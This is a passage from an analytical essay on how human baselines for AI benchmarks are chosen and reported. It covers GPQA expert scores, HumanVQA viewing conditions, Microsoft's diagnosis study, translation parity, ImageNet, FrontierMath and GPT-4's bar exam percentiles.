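| 74% | o1 (o1-preview only by majority vote) | September 2024 |
| 81.2% | o3 | Late 2024 when announced, April 2025 when released |

Using the highest baseline therefore delays the date when AI passes the expert score by about seven months if the model has to be on general release, and by about three if an announcement is enough. These dates are based only on OpenAI's models, and another developer may have released a model that passed 81.2% before April. A higher baseline shifts the date less when scores are rising faster.

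A model's score also depends on who runs the test. In Vals AI's own runs, o1 scored 73.2%, between 70% and 74%, and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.8%, less than one question short of the validators' score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8%, which would put it ahead of the validators.

Gaps like these are to be expected on a test of 198 questions. Epoch AI compared eight developers' reported Diamond scores with its own measurements, which had standard errors of roughly two to three points, and found no significant difference for any of them. Developers do not seem to be inflating their results, but a model only three or four points from an expert baseline can land above or below it by chance.

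### Scores since then

By September 2026 the leading models outscored the experts whichever baseline was used. OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's score is almost 15 points above the highest expert figure and 26 points above the score of the experts OpenAI recruited.

Whether the AI outscores the experts can also depend on how its refusals are marked. Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, has safeguards that make it refuse some scientific questions. Vals AI gave it a score of 93.18% using an Anthropic option that passes refused questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score drops to 55.56% if refusals count as failures. That is below all four expert figures. The higher score is more useful for judging what the model can do, but someone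 deciding whether to rely on it alone for chemistry might prefer the lower one.

Top scores leave little room to measure further improvement. A score of 96% means Astra disagreed with the answer key on about eight questions, and some of those may be errors in the key. Two experts can agree on an answer for the wrong reasons, so the selection rule doesn't guarantee that every Diamond question is sound. A model can also earn marks on a flawed question by working out what its author meant. In one GPQA physics question, the author attributes a property of quantum processes to a quantum state and gets a formula wrong, yet a physicist could still identify the intended answer. Gains in the last few points may therefore reflect skill at guessing the question writers' intent as well as knowledge of science.

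Vals AI has stopped running Diamond on new models because the scores are saturated. The current index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine tests, and Diamond isn't one of them.

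## The conditions under which the experts are tested

GPQA's expert scores differ because the people, the questions or the marking differed. Even when all three stay the same, a human score can change just as much depending on how long people get, what they may look up and whether they may ask a colleague. For open-ended work such as a translation, the score also depends on who grades it.

### The same people under four sets of rules

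The cleanest evidence comes from members of the public rather than experts. *HumanVQA*, whose audit of 49 human baselines found one with a stated time limit, also reports an experiment with 153 participants, most of them recruited through a website. They answered questions about pictures from ten tests that developers use for AI models. They saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for the eyes to move around it, or for as long as they liked. They read the question before or after seeing the picture.

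On questions with two possible answers, people scored 66.9% when they had only a glimpse of the material and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and took their time. The same people produced both scores, since every participant worked under all four combinations of viewing time and question order. Of 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the first human score and only six beat the second.

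People scored about 9 points higher when they looked for longer, and another 5 points higher when they also read the question first. When they had only a glimpse, reading the question first added less than 2 points, because they had no time to use what they knew. Tight time limits favour the AI, because a deadline short enough to rush a person seldom affects a model.

The tools people are given also affect their scores, even one as simple as zoom. V\*, one of the ten tests, depends on fine detail in high-resolution pictures. Its published human score is 98.95%, but HumanVQA's participants scored 60.6% at best, where guessing would give 50%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions selected and the answer formats differed. Much of the gap is probably due to the display, since participants saw each picture at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and could not enlarge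 it. On one V\* question, 13 of the 14 models that processed the picture and question together chose the right answer, while no more than two in five people did under any condition.

Most published baselines don't report which of these conditions applied. Of the 49 baselines in the audit, 28 omitted the number of people tested, and only one report gave the screen resolution. The original tests may have been careful, but without these details readers can't rule out that a model's lead of five or ten points over "humans" is due entirely to the viewing conditions.

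### Physicians without their usual resources

The gap is much larger in Microsoft's best-known medical comparison, where the human experts were also denied more resources. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, published between 2017 and 2025, into interactive exercises. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals only what each question or test would uncover. When the physician or AI system commits to a diagnosis, a second language model marks it against the published answer.

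Microsoft recruited 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience who practised in the United States or the United Kingdom. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, averaged 36 cases each, and got 19.9% right. The best physician got 41%. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 79.9% in an economical setting and 85.5% in its most accurate one.

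Those AI scores cover all 304 cases, but the physicians saw only 56 of them. The systems tended to do better on those 56, so including the other cases doesn't give the AI an advantage.

The physicians worked alone, typing their questions into a chat window. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They set no time limit but asked the physicians to finish as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor with an especially puzzling patient would normally read up on the possibilities, talk to a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist.

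Nori and colleagues defend the ban on the grounds that the cases are online, so a physician with a search engine could have looked up the answers. Search engines also display AI-written summaries, and Microsoft wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, not that of AI tools. The researchers chose generalists because the cases span more of medicine than any one doctor could be expected to master. They call their physician result a "first-order approximation" and acknowledge that doctors in practice have search, textbooks, colleagues and specialists.

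The ban on reference material addressed a legitimate worry about leaked answers, but it excluded far more than those answers. A closed library of textbooks and clinical guidelines would have kept the published cases out of reach while restoring some of what a doctor normally uses. In the exercise, the AI was also limited to asking questions, ordering tests and giving a diagnosis. But a ban on reference material favours the AI even when it applies to everyone, because a language model has absorbed a great deal of medical text in training, including much of what a doctor would look up.

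The AI also had something like colleagues, because in MAI-DxO one language model plays five roles, including a doctor who keeps a ranked list of likely diseases and another who looks for evidence against the favourite. The most accurate setting runs several of these panels and has a further panel choose among their answers. The panels account for little of the AI's lead over the physicians, which was more than 65 points. Without a panel, o3 scored 78.6%, compared with 81.9% with one panel and 85.5% with several, a gain of about 7 points.

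Practice with the format also favoured the AI, though again not by much. Microsoft's developers refined MAI-DxO on the 248 older cases before they ran it on the newest 56. The physicians never learned whether their diagnoses were right, so they could not adjust their approach. Their gatekeeper also rejected vague requests such as "blood work" and required the name of a specific test, such as "CBC". But o3 on its own, with only a short, generic prompt, still scored nearly four times as high as the physicians.

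Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the AI should be compared with one physician or a hospital's whole team. The cases give a rough idea of how a team would do. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study that used the same series, describes them as puzzles that generally end in a definitive diagnosis, confirmed by pathology. The patients' own doctors, who had laboratories, specialists and as much time as they needed, usually found out what was wrong. So the human score on these cases could be a fifth or close to 100%, depending on which doctors are counted and what they had to work with. The higher figure isn't a fair baseline either, because a case that nobody solved would make a poor puzzle and probably wouldn't have appeared in the series.

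We can't tell from the study how much normal resources would have helped the 21 physicians, but they would have needed to quadruple their score to match even the economical version of MAI-DxO. Books and a colleague would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. The result is good evidence that the system beats unaided generalists on hard cases, but weak evidence about specialists or hospital teams and little evidence about an ordinary clinic. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the AI would have diagnosed a disease that wasn't there. Doctors' habit of suspecting common and minor illnesses first is sensible in a clinic but probably lowered the physicians' scores here.

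### Graders and the 2018 translation claim

Unlike a diagnosis, which can be checked against a pathology report, a translation has no single right answer, so somebody has to judge it. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) announced that a Microsoft system had reached the quality of professional human translators. The choice of judges helped to produce this famous result.

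Bilingual graders scored each translated sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it conveyed the meaning of the original. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and those of the human translation. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5. The researchers cautioned that parity did not mean the machine was better, free of errors, or as good in other languages and on other kinds of text.

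Under a definition like this, less reliable graders make it easier for a machine to reach parity, because they make a significant difference harder to find. Hassan and colleagues used crowd workers, screened out those who failed to notice deliberately spoiled translations, and repeated one round of grading three times. Nearly the same 15 people did the grading each time, so the repeats showed that these graders were fairly consistent, but not that better-qualified graders would agree with them.

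*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) changed how the same human and machine translations were graded. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the translations of 299 sentences. The professionals ranked the human version significantly higher, but the researchers did not. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

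In a second experiment, all the graders were professional translators, and the amount of text they saw varied. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) had already reported that graders favour human translation more strongly when they judge whole documents. The table shows these results beside the original one.

| Graders | What they judged | Verdict on accuracy or overall quality |
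|---|---|---|
| Bilingual crowd workers | Single sentences | No significant difference |
| Three bilingual researchers | Sentences in their original order, with the neighbouring Chinese sentences | No significant difference |
| Two professional translators | The same | Human translation better |
| Professional translators | Isolated sentences in random order | No significant difference (49.5% of judgements for the machine, 41.4% for the human) |
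| Professional translators | Whole news articles | Human translation better (52.0% for the human, 37.0% for the machine) |

Expert graders needed context to judge translations well, as the fourth row shows. In one article, the machine translated the name of the same event as "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A grader who sees only the second sentence may have little reason to object. Grading sentence by sentence favours the machine, because it gives human translators no credit for keeping track of the whole article.

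The choice of texts also favored the machine in the 2018 comparison. Half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English, and translations tend to use simpler and less varied language than original writing. On that half, Läubli and colleagues' graders rated the machine slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments below the first row of the table used only texts originally written in Chinese.

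The re-evaluation used at most five graders in any experiment and covered one kind of text in one pair of languages. But results from English to Czech support its findings. A system that outscored the human translation in 2018 at WMT, the field's annual competition, did significantly worse than the human a year later, after the organisers began showing graders the surrounding document and using only original texts. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) lists graders' expertise among the recurring concerns in 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024.

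By 2025, machine translation was usually matching or beating human translation under the stricter conditions. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators judged translations in the context of whole documents. The human translation finished in the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat it in 10. The human translation was still well ahead from English into Icelandic, by 87.5 to 77.6, but from English into Chinese it scored 82.1 against 88.4 for the best system. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) places the change between 2023 and 2024. In the WMT rounds with the most detailed error marking, the human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024.

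Graders can miss a machine's mistakes if nobody tells them where to look. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 passages that most leading systems mistranslate, each with written rules about the specific mistake to check for. One English sentence mentions two nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record, and the systems translate "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses.

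Twenty-two fluent annotators scored a sample of these translations twice, first without the rules and then with them. Without the rules, the human translations averaged 81.4 and those of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 77.0. With the rules, the averages were 90.8 and 68.1, so the human lead grew from about 4 points to almost 23. Some of that growth comes from the test's design, because the same person wrote both the rules and the human translation for each passage. The collectors also looked for passages that machines translate badly, so the results don't describe everyday translation, where the best systems now match or exceed routine professional work, at least between widely used languages.

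### Pay, motivation and help from machines

Microsoft's 2018 study included three human translations of the same news articles. The one by translators whom Microsoft had told to work from scratch, without online translation engines, averaged 68.5. A version in which people corrected the output of Google Translate scored 67.3. The translation originally supplied by the competition, which was known to contain errors, scored 62.1. If Microsoft had used that last version as its human baseline, its system would have appeared far better than human translators instead of level with them.

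Pay may explain some of this spread. Hassan and colleagues write that human translations used for such tests are often crowd-sourced, and that the workers frequently start from machine output or have only a rudimentary grasp of one of the languages. Läubli and colleagues write that translators have limited time and attention, and do better work when they can check it or when their reputation depends on it. Kocmi and colleagues add that the professional translations in their competition aren't necessarily checked the way a sworn translation or a published novel would be. This suggests that low pay and low stakes favour the AI, but none of these studies paid the same people two different rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

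Motivation affects graders as well. Microsoft's crowd workers could earn more by completing several rounds, and Hassan and colleagues think this probably made them more careful. But graders also learn as they go and get tired, and Läubli and colleagues suspect both happened in their own experiments. Fatigue clearly favours the AI when it affects the people taking a test, but when it affects graders it makes real differences harder to detect, which favours whichever side is actually worse.

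Banning AI help can strengthen or weaken the human baseline. In 2018, people who corrected Google Translate's output did slightly but significantly worse than those who translated from scratch, perhaps because they left some of the machine's phrasing in place. Banning machine help therefore made the human baseline stronger. In 2025, the ban probably weakened the baseline for Microsoft's physicians, because they went without help from models that could solve more than three-quarters of the cases. Whether a ban favours the AI depends on how good the available AI is compared with the expert, and on whether the expert can tell when to trust it.

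### Normal working conditions or identical ones

Evaluators can let experts work as they normally do, or hold experts and models to the same rules. The argument for the same rules is that evaluators can then attribute a difference in scores to the test-takers. *HumanVQA* recommends giving people and models the same questions, answer options and scoring. In its tests, replacing two answer options with the original sets of up to five lowered people's accuracy by 16 to 21 points and the models' by 18 to 26. An evaluator who gave one side two options and the other side the original set could therefore create a large lead even if both were equally able.

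It is harder to give experts and AI the same working conditions than the same questions and marking. The physicians and the AI both went without a library, but only the physicians normally depend on one. Equal time limits also affect them differently, since 12 minutes is short for a doctor and long for a language model. An evaluator could equalise cost instead. Microsoft's economical setting does well on that measure, with tests and visits costing about $2,400 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. But those figures cover the patient's bill and not the physicians' thinking time, and there is no obvious way to convert that time into an equivalent amount of computing.

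Testing experts under their normal working conditions avoids these puzzles and shows employers and patients whether the AI does better than what they have now. But experts with an internet connection can find published answers, so the evaluator needs unpublished tasks or a closed set of references. Experts also increasingly use AI in their normal work. If the physicians had used o3, their score would have partly reflected o3's performance, and comparing it with o3's own score would no longer have measured the difference between human and machine.

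A reasonable solution to that second problem is to test experts using AI as a separate group. The 2023 study of the same medical cases tested a language model alone and, separately, clinicians who could use it while drawing up their own lists of possible diagnoses. Comparing the two shows whether the clinician still adds anything. This comparison can't replace an unaided baseline, but it is more relevant to a hospital deciding how to use the model.

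The better test conditions depend on the claim. To show that a model reasons better than physicians, researchers need to give both the same questions and mark the answers the same way, and they have good reason to deny both outside help. To show that it would do better than the physicians a patient sees today, they have to let those physicians consult their books and colleagues. Microsoft's comparison addresses the first claim, and people are wrong to cite it for the second.

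Evaluators could often afford to test experts both with and without reference materials and colleagues. The physicians in Microsoft's study made 764 diagnoses at just under 12 minutes each, about 150 hours of work in total. A second group with textbooks and a colleague to consult would have taken longer per case, but the expense would have been modest for a company of Microsoft's size, and the comparison would have measured the advantage that the first group gave up.

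## Averages, best performers and percentiles

An evaluator has to turn the experts' scores into one number, and there are several ways to do it. The eight imaginary biologists in the opening example averaged 50 out of 100. Their median, the midpoint of the ranked scores, was 47, and the best of them scored 74. The AI system scored 60, which beat the average and the median but not the best biologist. The evaluator could also pool the group by counting every question that at least one of the eight answered correctly, which would give a human score between 74 and 100.

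### How group size affects an average and a best score

The standard error of an average measures how far it is likely to be from the average of the whole reference population. For a random sample of n people,

standard error = SD / √n

Suppose experts' scores on a test are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. The average of five experts' scores has a standard error of 15/√5, or 6.7 points. Halving the standard error would take 20 experts.

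The best score behaves differently, because it tends to rise as more people take the test. For n people drawn at random from a normal distribution,

expected best score = mean + SD × c<sub>n</sub>, where c<sub>n</sub> = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)<sup>n−1</sup> dx

Here x is a score in SDs above the mean, φ(x) is how common that score is, and Φ(x) is the share of people who score below it. The terms inside the integral describe one particular person scoring x while the other n − 1 score lower. The integral is multiplied by n because any of the n people could be the top scorer. A computer can evaluate the integral for any group size.

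| People tested | Standard error of the average | c<sub>n</sub> | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 0.85 | 63 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 1.16 | 67 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 1.63 | 74 |
| 24 | 3.1 | 1.95 | 79 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.51 | 88 |

An AI that scores 70 does better than the expected best of five people but worse than the expected best of 12, even though the extra seven are no more able than the first five. A claim that an AI is "better than the best expert we tested" therefore means little unless the evaluator says how many experts took the test.

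A best score is also less stable than an average. In this example, the best score among 24 people would typically vary by nearly 8 points from one group to the next, compared with 3 points for the average. The top scorer is usually lucky on the day as well as highly able, and would probably do a little worse on a second test.

### Twelve accountants and one image annotator

In October 2026 Mercor, a company that sells experts' labour and data, published a study of 12 licensed junior accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes the four tasks, which were based on closing a company's books at the end of a month. The accountants had to find the right numbers in working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Working without AI, they averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20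 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

The accountants' results ranged from 0% to about 90%. These seem to be scores on single tasks, so the best accountant's average over all four may be lower. Because the range is so wide, when AI overtook the accountants depends on whether it is compared with their average or their best result. OpenAI's o3 passed their average in spring 2025. GPT-5, released that August, reached about 69%, far above the average but well below the best result. More recent leading models score at or near 100%.

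The gap is too big for sampling error to explain, even with only twelve people. Scores between 0% and 90% that average 37% can't have an SD much above 46 points. Even with an SD that large, the standard error would be about 13 points and the top of the 95% confidence interval would be about 66%. Junior accountants like these would therefore almost certainly average well below Opus 5 on these tasks. The study is less informative about how many of them could match it. If 22% of such accountants could get a perfect score, a random sample of twelve would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

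The tasks contain hidden requirements that build on one another, so a single overlooked number could produce a very low score, and the accountants' 37% doesn't mean they got 63% of the work wrong. The task writers expected about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, so the accountants did slightly better than predicted. Mercor has a commercial interest in its benchmarks, but Barton is open about their limits. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and none of the background knowledge people pick up in a job, and the tasks left out work such as talking to clients.

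The best-known human baseline in image recognition rested largely on one person, an even smaller sample. In the annual ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and a photograph counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports results for two human annotators. One practised on 500 images, labelled another 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

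The 5.1% became the standard figure for human error. A 2015 paper reported a program with an error rate of 4.94% and described it as the first to surpass human-level performance on the challenge. The standard error of an error rate p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.6 percentage points for 5.1% of 1,500 images. The program's lead was 0.16 points. This standard error covers only the chance variation in which images the annotator saw. It doesn't include how much people differ, which nobody can estimate from one person.

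A third human figure counts an image as an error only if both annotators got it wrong. That happened with five of the 204 images they both labelled, an error rate of 2.4%. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 4.9% of the same images wrong. Human error on ImageNet was therefore 2.4%, 5.1% or 12.0%, depending on how it was measured, and the 2015 program beat only the two higher figures.

Later researchers trained the human participants more thoroughly and checked the image labels more carefully. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), three labellers spent months re-annotating 40,000 images before five people trained as labellers and took the full 1,000-category test. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues rechecked a separate part of ImageNet and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images belonged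 in more than one category. If the labels in the 2014 comparison were similarly flawed, a difference of 0.16 points was meaningless.

### Best attempts and pooled teams

TasteVal, the test of skill at designing AI experiments, uses the best human attempt at each of its eight tasks as the baseline. This baseline can be higher than the best individual's average score. If one expert scores 60 on the first task and 40 on the second, and another does the reverse, both average 50 but the baseline is 60. An average of three people attempted each task. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three people will on average score 0.85 SD above the mean, which is roughly the 80th percentile of such experts. For a task that only two people attempted, the figure is 0.56 SD, or about the 71st percentile.

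Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with this baseline in two ways. To measure efficiency, they check how soon the side with the higher final score reached the other side's final score. If the best expert ended 40 hours of computing with a score that the model had reached after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. To measure quality, they ignore the time taken and compare the final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak submission gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

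| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best human attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |

Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as good as the best experts or 14% better, depending on the measure. It is the only one of these four models whose whole interval is above the human baseline.

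The scoring rule favours the humans, because each model's figure averages six attempts per task while the human figure is the best of two or more. Opus 4.8 fell slightly short of the best human attempts on efficiency, so it may already have matched or beaten the average expert. The intervals understate the uncertainty, because Jaffe and Sherburn calculated them by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts while keeping the human results fixed. This ignores chance differences in who was recruited, which matter more because they also report a large variance in human performance.

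Whether OpenAI's o4-mini outperformed humans on FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics questions, depends on whether the human teams' results are averaged or pooled. FrontierMath's developer, Epoch AI, held a human competition near Boston on 30 March 2025, and its announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, promised "clear human performance benchmarks". According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty strong undergraduates and subject specialists formed eight teams, which had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 questions. The average team solved 19% of them, and o4-mini, on its medium setting, solved 22%. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every question that at least one team solved.

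The model solved five of the 23 questions. The average team solved between four and five, the strongest teams about six, and all the teams together eight. Every question the model solved was also solved by at least one team. With so few questions, the standard error of the model's score is almost 9 percentage points, so its lead over the average team could easily be chance, and Epoch AI judged the two roughly on par.

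The human average probably understates what a fully staffed team could do, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields that the questions covered. The pooled score favors the humans, because it allows them up to eight tries at each question, while the model had one.

Pooling helps more when the teams solve different questions. If each team had an independent 19% chance on every question, at least one of the eight would solve a given question with probability 1 − 0.81<sup>8</sup>, or about 81%. The actual figure was 35%, because the teams mostly solved the same questions. A model's repeated attempts also overlap. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solves 29% of FrontierMath in one attempt and 43% if any of eight attempts counts, whereas independent attempts would have reached 94%. Anyone comparing a model with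 eight pooled teams should consider pooling eight of the model's attempts too.

The competition questions were also harder than FrontierMath as a whole: 70% were at research level, compared with 40% of the full test. Epoch AI adjusted for this, which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pool's to 52%, and suggested a human baseline of 30% to 50% for the full test. The adjustment is doubtful, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because the same method predicts a score of 37% for o4-mini on the full test, and the model actually scored 19%. If the adjustment inflates human scores in the same proportion, the human range would be about 15% to 27%.

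### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Reporting a percentile avoids the choice between an average and a best performer, but the percentile depends on who else is in the group. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared the same score with different groups of people.

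GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, with 158 from the multiple-choice half and 140 from the written half. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so people rely on unofficial conversions. The claim that GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile matches a chart based on a similar Illinois exam from February 2019. Most people who sit the exam in February are trying again after failing in July, and they tend to score lower. The Illinois median was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the July chart.

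Nearly a quarter of July's test takers are repeating the exam too, so Martínez next estimated how first-time takers score. Their average works out at 287.6, but nobody publishes their SD. Martínez inferred it from New York's pass mark and pass rate with the formula

SD = (pass mark − mean) / z

where z is the number of SDs from the mean at which a normal distribution has the right share of people below it. The resulting percentiles imply an SD of about 35 points. GPT-4's score is then 0.3 SD above the average, at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers.

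To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, Martínez then removed everyone who would have failed. The most common pass mark is 270, and about 31% of first-time takers score below it. Another 31% score between 270 and 298. The people who pass make up the remaining 69%, and GPT-4 beats 31 out of every 69 of them, which puts it at the 45th percentile. (The abstract says 48th, the value Martínez calculates for a score of 300.)

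| Comparison group | Percentile at 270 (common pass mark) | Percentile at 298 (GPT-4) | Percentile at 330 | Percentile at 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 58 | Just under 90 | 99 | Over 99 |
| July test takers | 37 | 68 | 96 | Over 99 |
| First-time test takers | 31 | 62 | 88 | 98 |
| Those who passed | 0 | 45 | 83 | 97 |

The choice of comparison group greatly affects the percentile of a score like GPT-4's, which is somewhat above the middle of the range, but hardly affects the percentile of a score near the top. A model that scored 360 would be in the top 3% of every group.

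The overall percentile also doesn't show the large difference between the two halves of the exam. Among people who passed, GPT-4 was at about the 69th percentile on multiple choice but only the 15th on the written half, which is closer to what lawyers do. The written result may still be too high, because the researchers who marked GPT-4's essays compared them with examples of good answers, without the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners receive. If they gave it nine points too many, its position on the written half would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th.

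GPT-4's percentile also depends on the prompt. Martínez reproduced its multiple-choice score, then tried a bare request to answer each question and a detailed prompt with worked examples. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 scored at the 48th percentile on multiple choice with the bare request and at the 82nd with the detailed prompt.

The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion when an early version appeared in 2023, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The reanalysis doesn't change their main finding that GPT-4 passed, since it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark. The disagreement is over which test takers it should be ranked against. Martínez thinks first-time takers are the fairest group, or those who pass if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research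 suggests*. That seems right. The February group is the hardest to defend, because a reader who hears "top 10% of test takers" won't assume that most of those test takers had failed the previous exam.

### Percentiles in definitions of general AI

The same problem affects attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a scale that runs from "Emerging", about as good as an unskilled human, to "Superhuman". A "Competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at least at the 90th and an "Exceptional" one at least at the 99th. A system can earn a rating for a single task, or for general ability if it reaches the standard on most cognitive tasks.

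"Skilled adults" are adults with the relevant skill. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't set a minimum level of skill. On the bar exam, GPT-4 would come within a point or so of "Expert" if the skilled adults are February's test takers, reach "Competent" if they are the first-time takers, and fall short of "Competent" if they are the people who passed.

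Morris and colleagues criticize an earlier definition of AGI for leaving open the question "which people?", but the comparison group also shifts in their own examples. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Their own rule calls for comparing it with people who know how to draw, which might have led to a lower rating. They leave the design of a test to others.

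*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a different standard, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", but doesn't specify how well educated that adult is. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) define the comparison group more precisely in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later framework from Google DeepMind. They propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning.

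Naming the population lets other researchers recruit a similar sample and check the result. The choice of population also changes what the percentile means. A cross-section of educated adults is a reasonable comparison for memory or attention, but a very low standard for a specialised subject. Most people who finished secondary school have never studied organic chemistry, so an average chemistry student might rank above the 99th percentile of them. The 99th percentile on this scale could therefore be a very different level of ability from the "99th percentile of skilled adults" on the earlier one.

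Showing that a system is above a high percentile also takes far more people than most evaluators test. Suppose a system outscores everyone in a random sample of n people. For an evaluator to be 95% confident that it is above the 50th percentile of the population, 0.5<sup>n</sup> must be no more than 0.05, which takes five people. The 90th percentile takes 29 people and the 99th takes 299. TasteVal tested 24 experts across all its tasks and Mercor tested 12. No random sample would be large enough to show that a system is "Superhuman", which means that it outperforms every human. Burnell and colleagues note that even the uncertainty around a sample's highest score is difficult to quantify.

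## How much people with the same degree or licence differ

The twelve accountants Mercor tested were all licensed, but their scores ranged from 0% to about 90%. That sample is too small to show whether the whole profession varies that much. Studies of economists, radiologists and programmers give a better idea because they compare hundreds or thousands of people with similar credentials, mostly within one country.

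### Economists with new doctorates

Conley and Onder (2014), in *The research productivity of new PhDs in economics*, followed people who earned economics doctorates in North America between 1986 and 2000 and counted what they had published six years after graduating. They weighted papers by journal. An article in the American Economic Review (AER), one of the field's most prestigious journals, counts as 1, and an article in a lesser journal counts as a fraction of that. The median graduate of the top ten departments combined had fewer than 0.03 AER-equivalent papers.

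The figure is hardly better at the most famous departments. Marginal Revolution's *Academic economics is more winner-take-all than you might think* (2013), which quotes an earlier version of the study, gives 0.04 for Harvard's median graduate. *Surprisingly high non-success?* (Sundstrom, 2014) reproduces a passage that gives a median of zero for most of the top five departments. A small minority in each class did most of the successful research. *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs* (Niepelt) quotes Conley and Onder's estimate that only the top 10–20% of a typical class are likely to build a record that might earn tenure at a medium-level research university.

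Publication records varied more within departments than between them. Carnegie Mellon ranked below Chicago, Pennsylvania, Stanford and Berkeley, but its graduates at the 85th percentile of their class published more than their counterparts from any of the other four. The best graduate of Illinois or Toronto in a given year published about as much as the third-best from Berkeley, Pennsylvania or Yale. An evaluator who recruits only from famous departments will therefore get a very mixed group and exclude some of the strongest people.

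Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, analysed the careers of 295,089 professors at US universities that grant PhDs. Just 20.4% of universities had trained 80% of the professors with US doctorates, and five universities had trained about one in eight. Depending on the field, only 5% to 23% of professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them.

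This concentration shows who gets hired, not necessarily who is good. Wapman and colleagues measured a university's prestige by where its graduates found jobs, so a department that hires on reputation raises the prestige of the places it hires from. They also cite evidence that professors at prestigious universities have more resources, write more papers and do better in peer review when reviewers can see who they are. Part of the gap in later output could come from the job rather than the person. Wapman and colleagues warn against using these patterns to predict individual careers.

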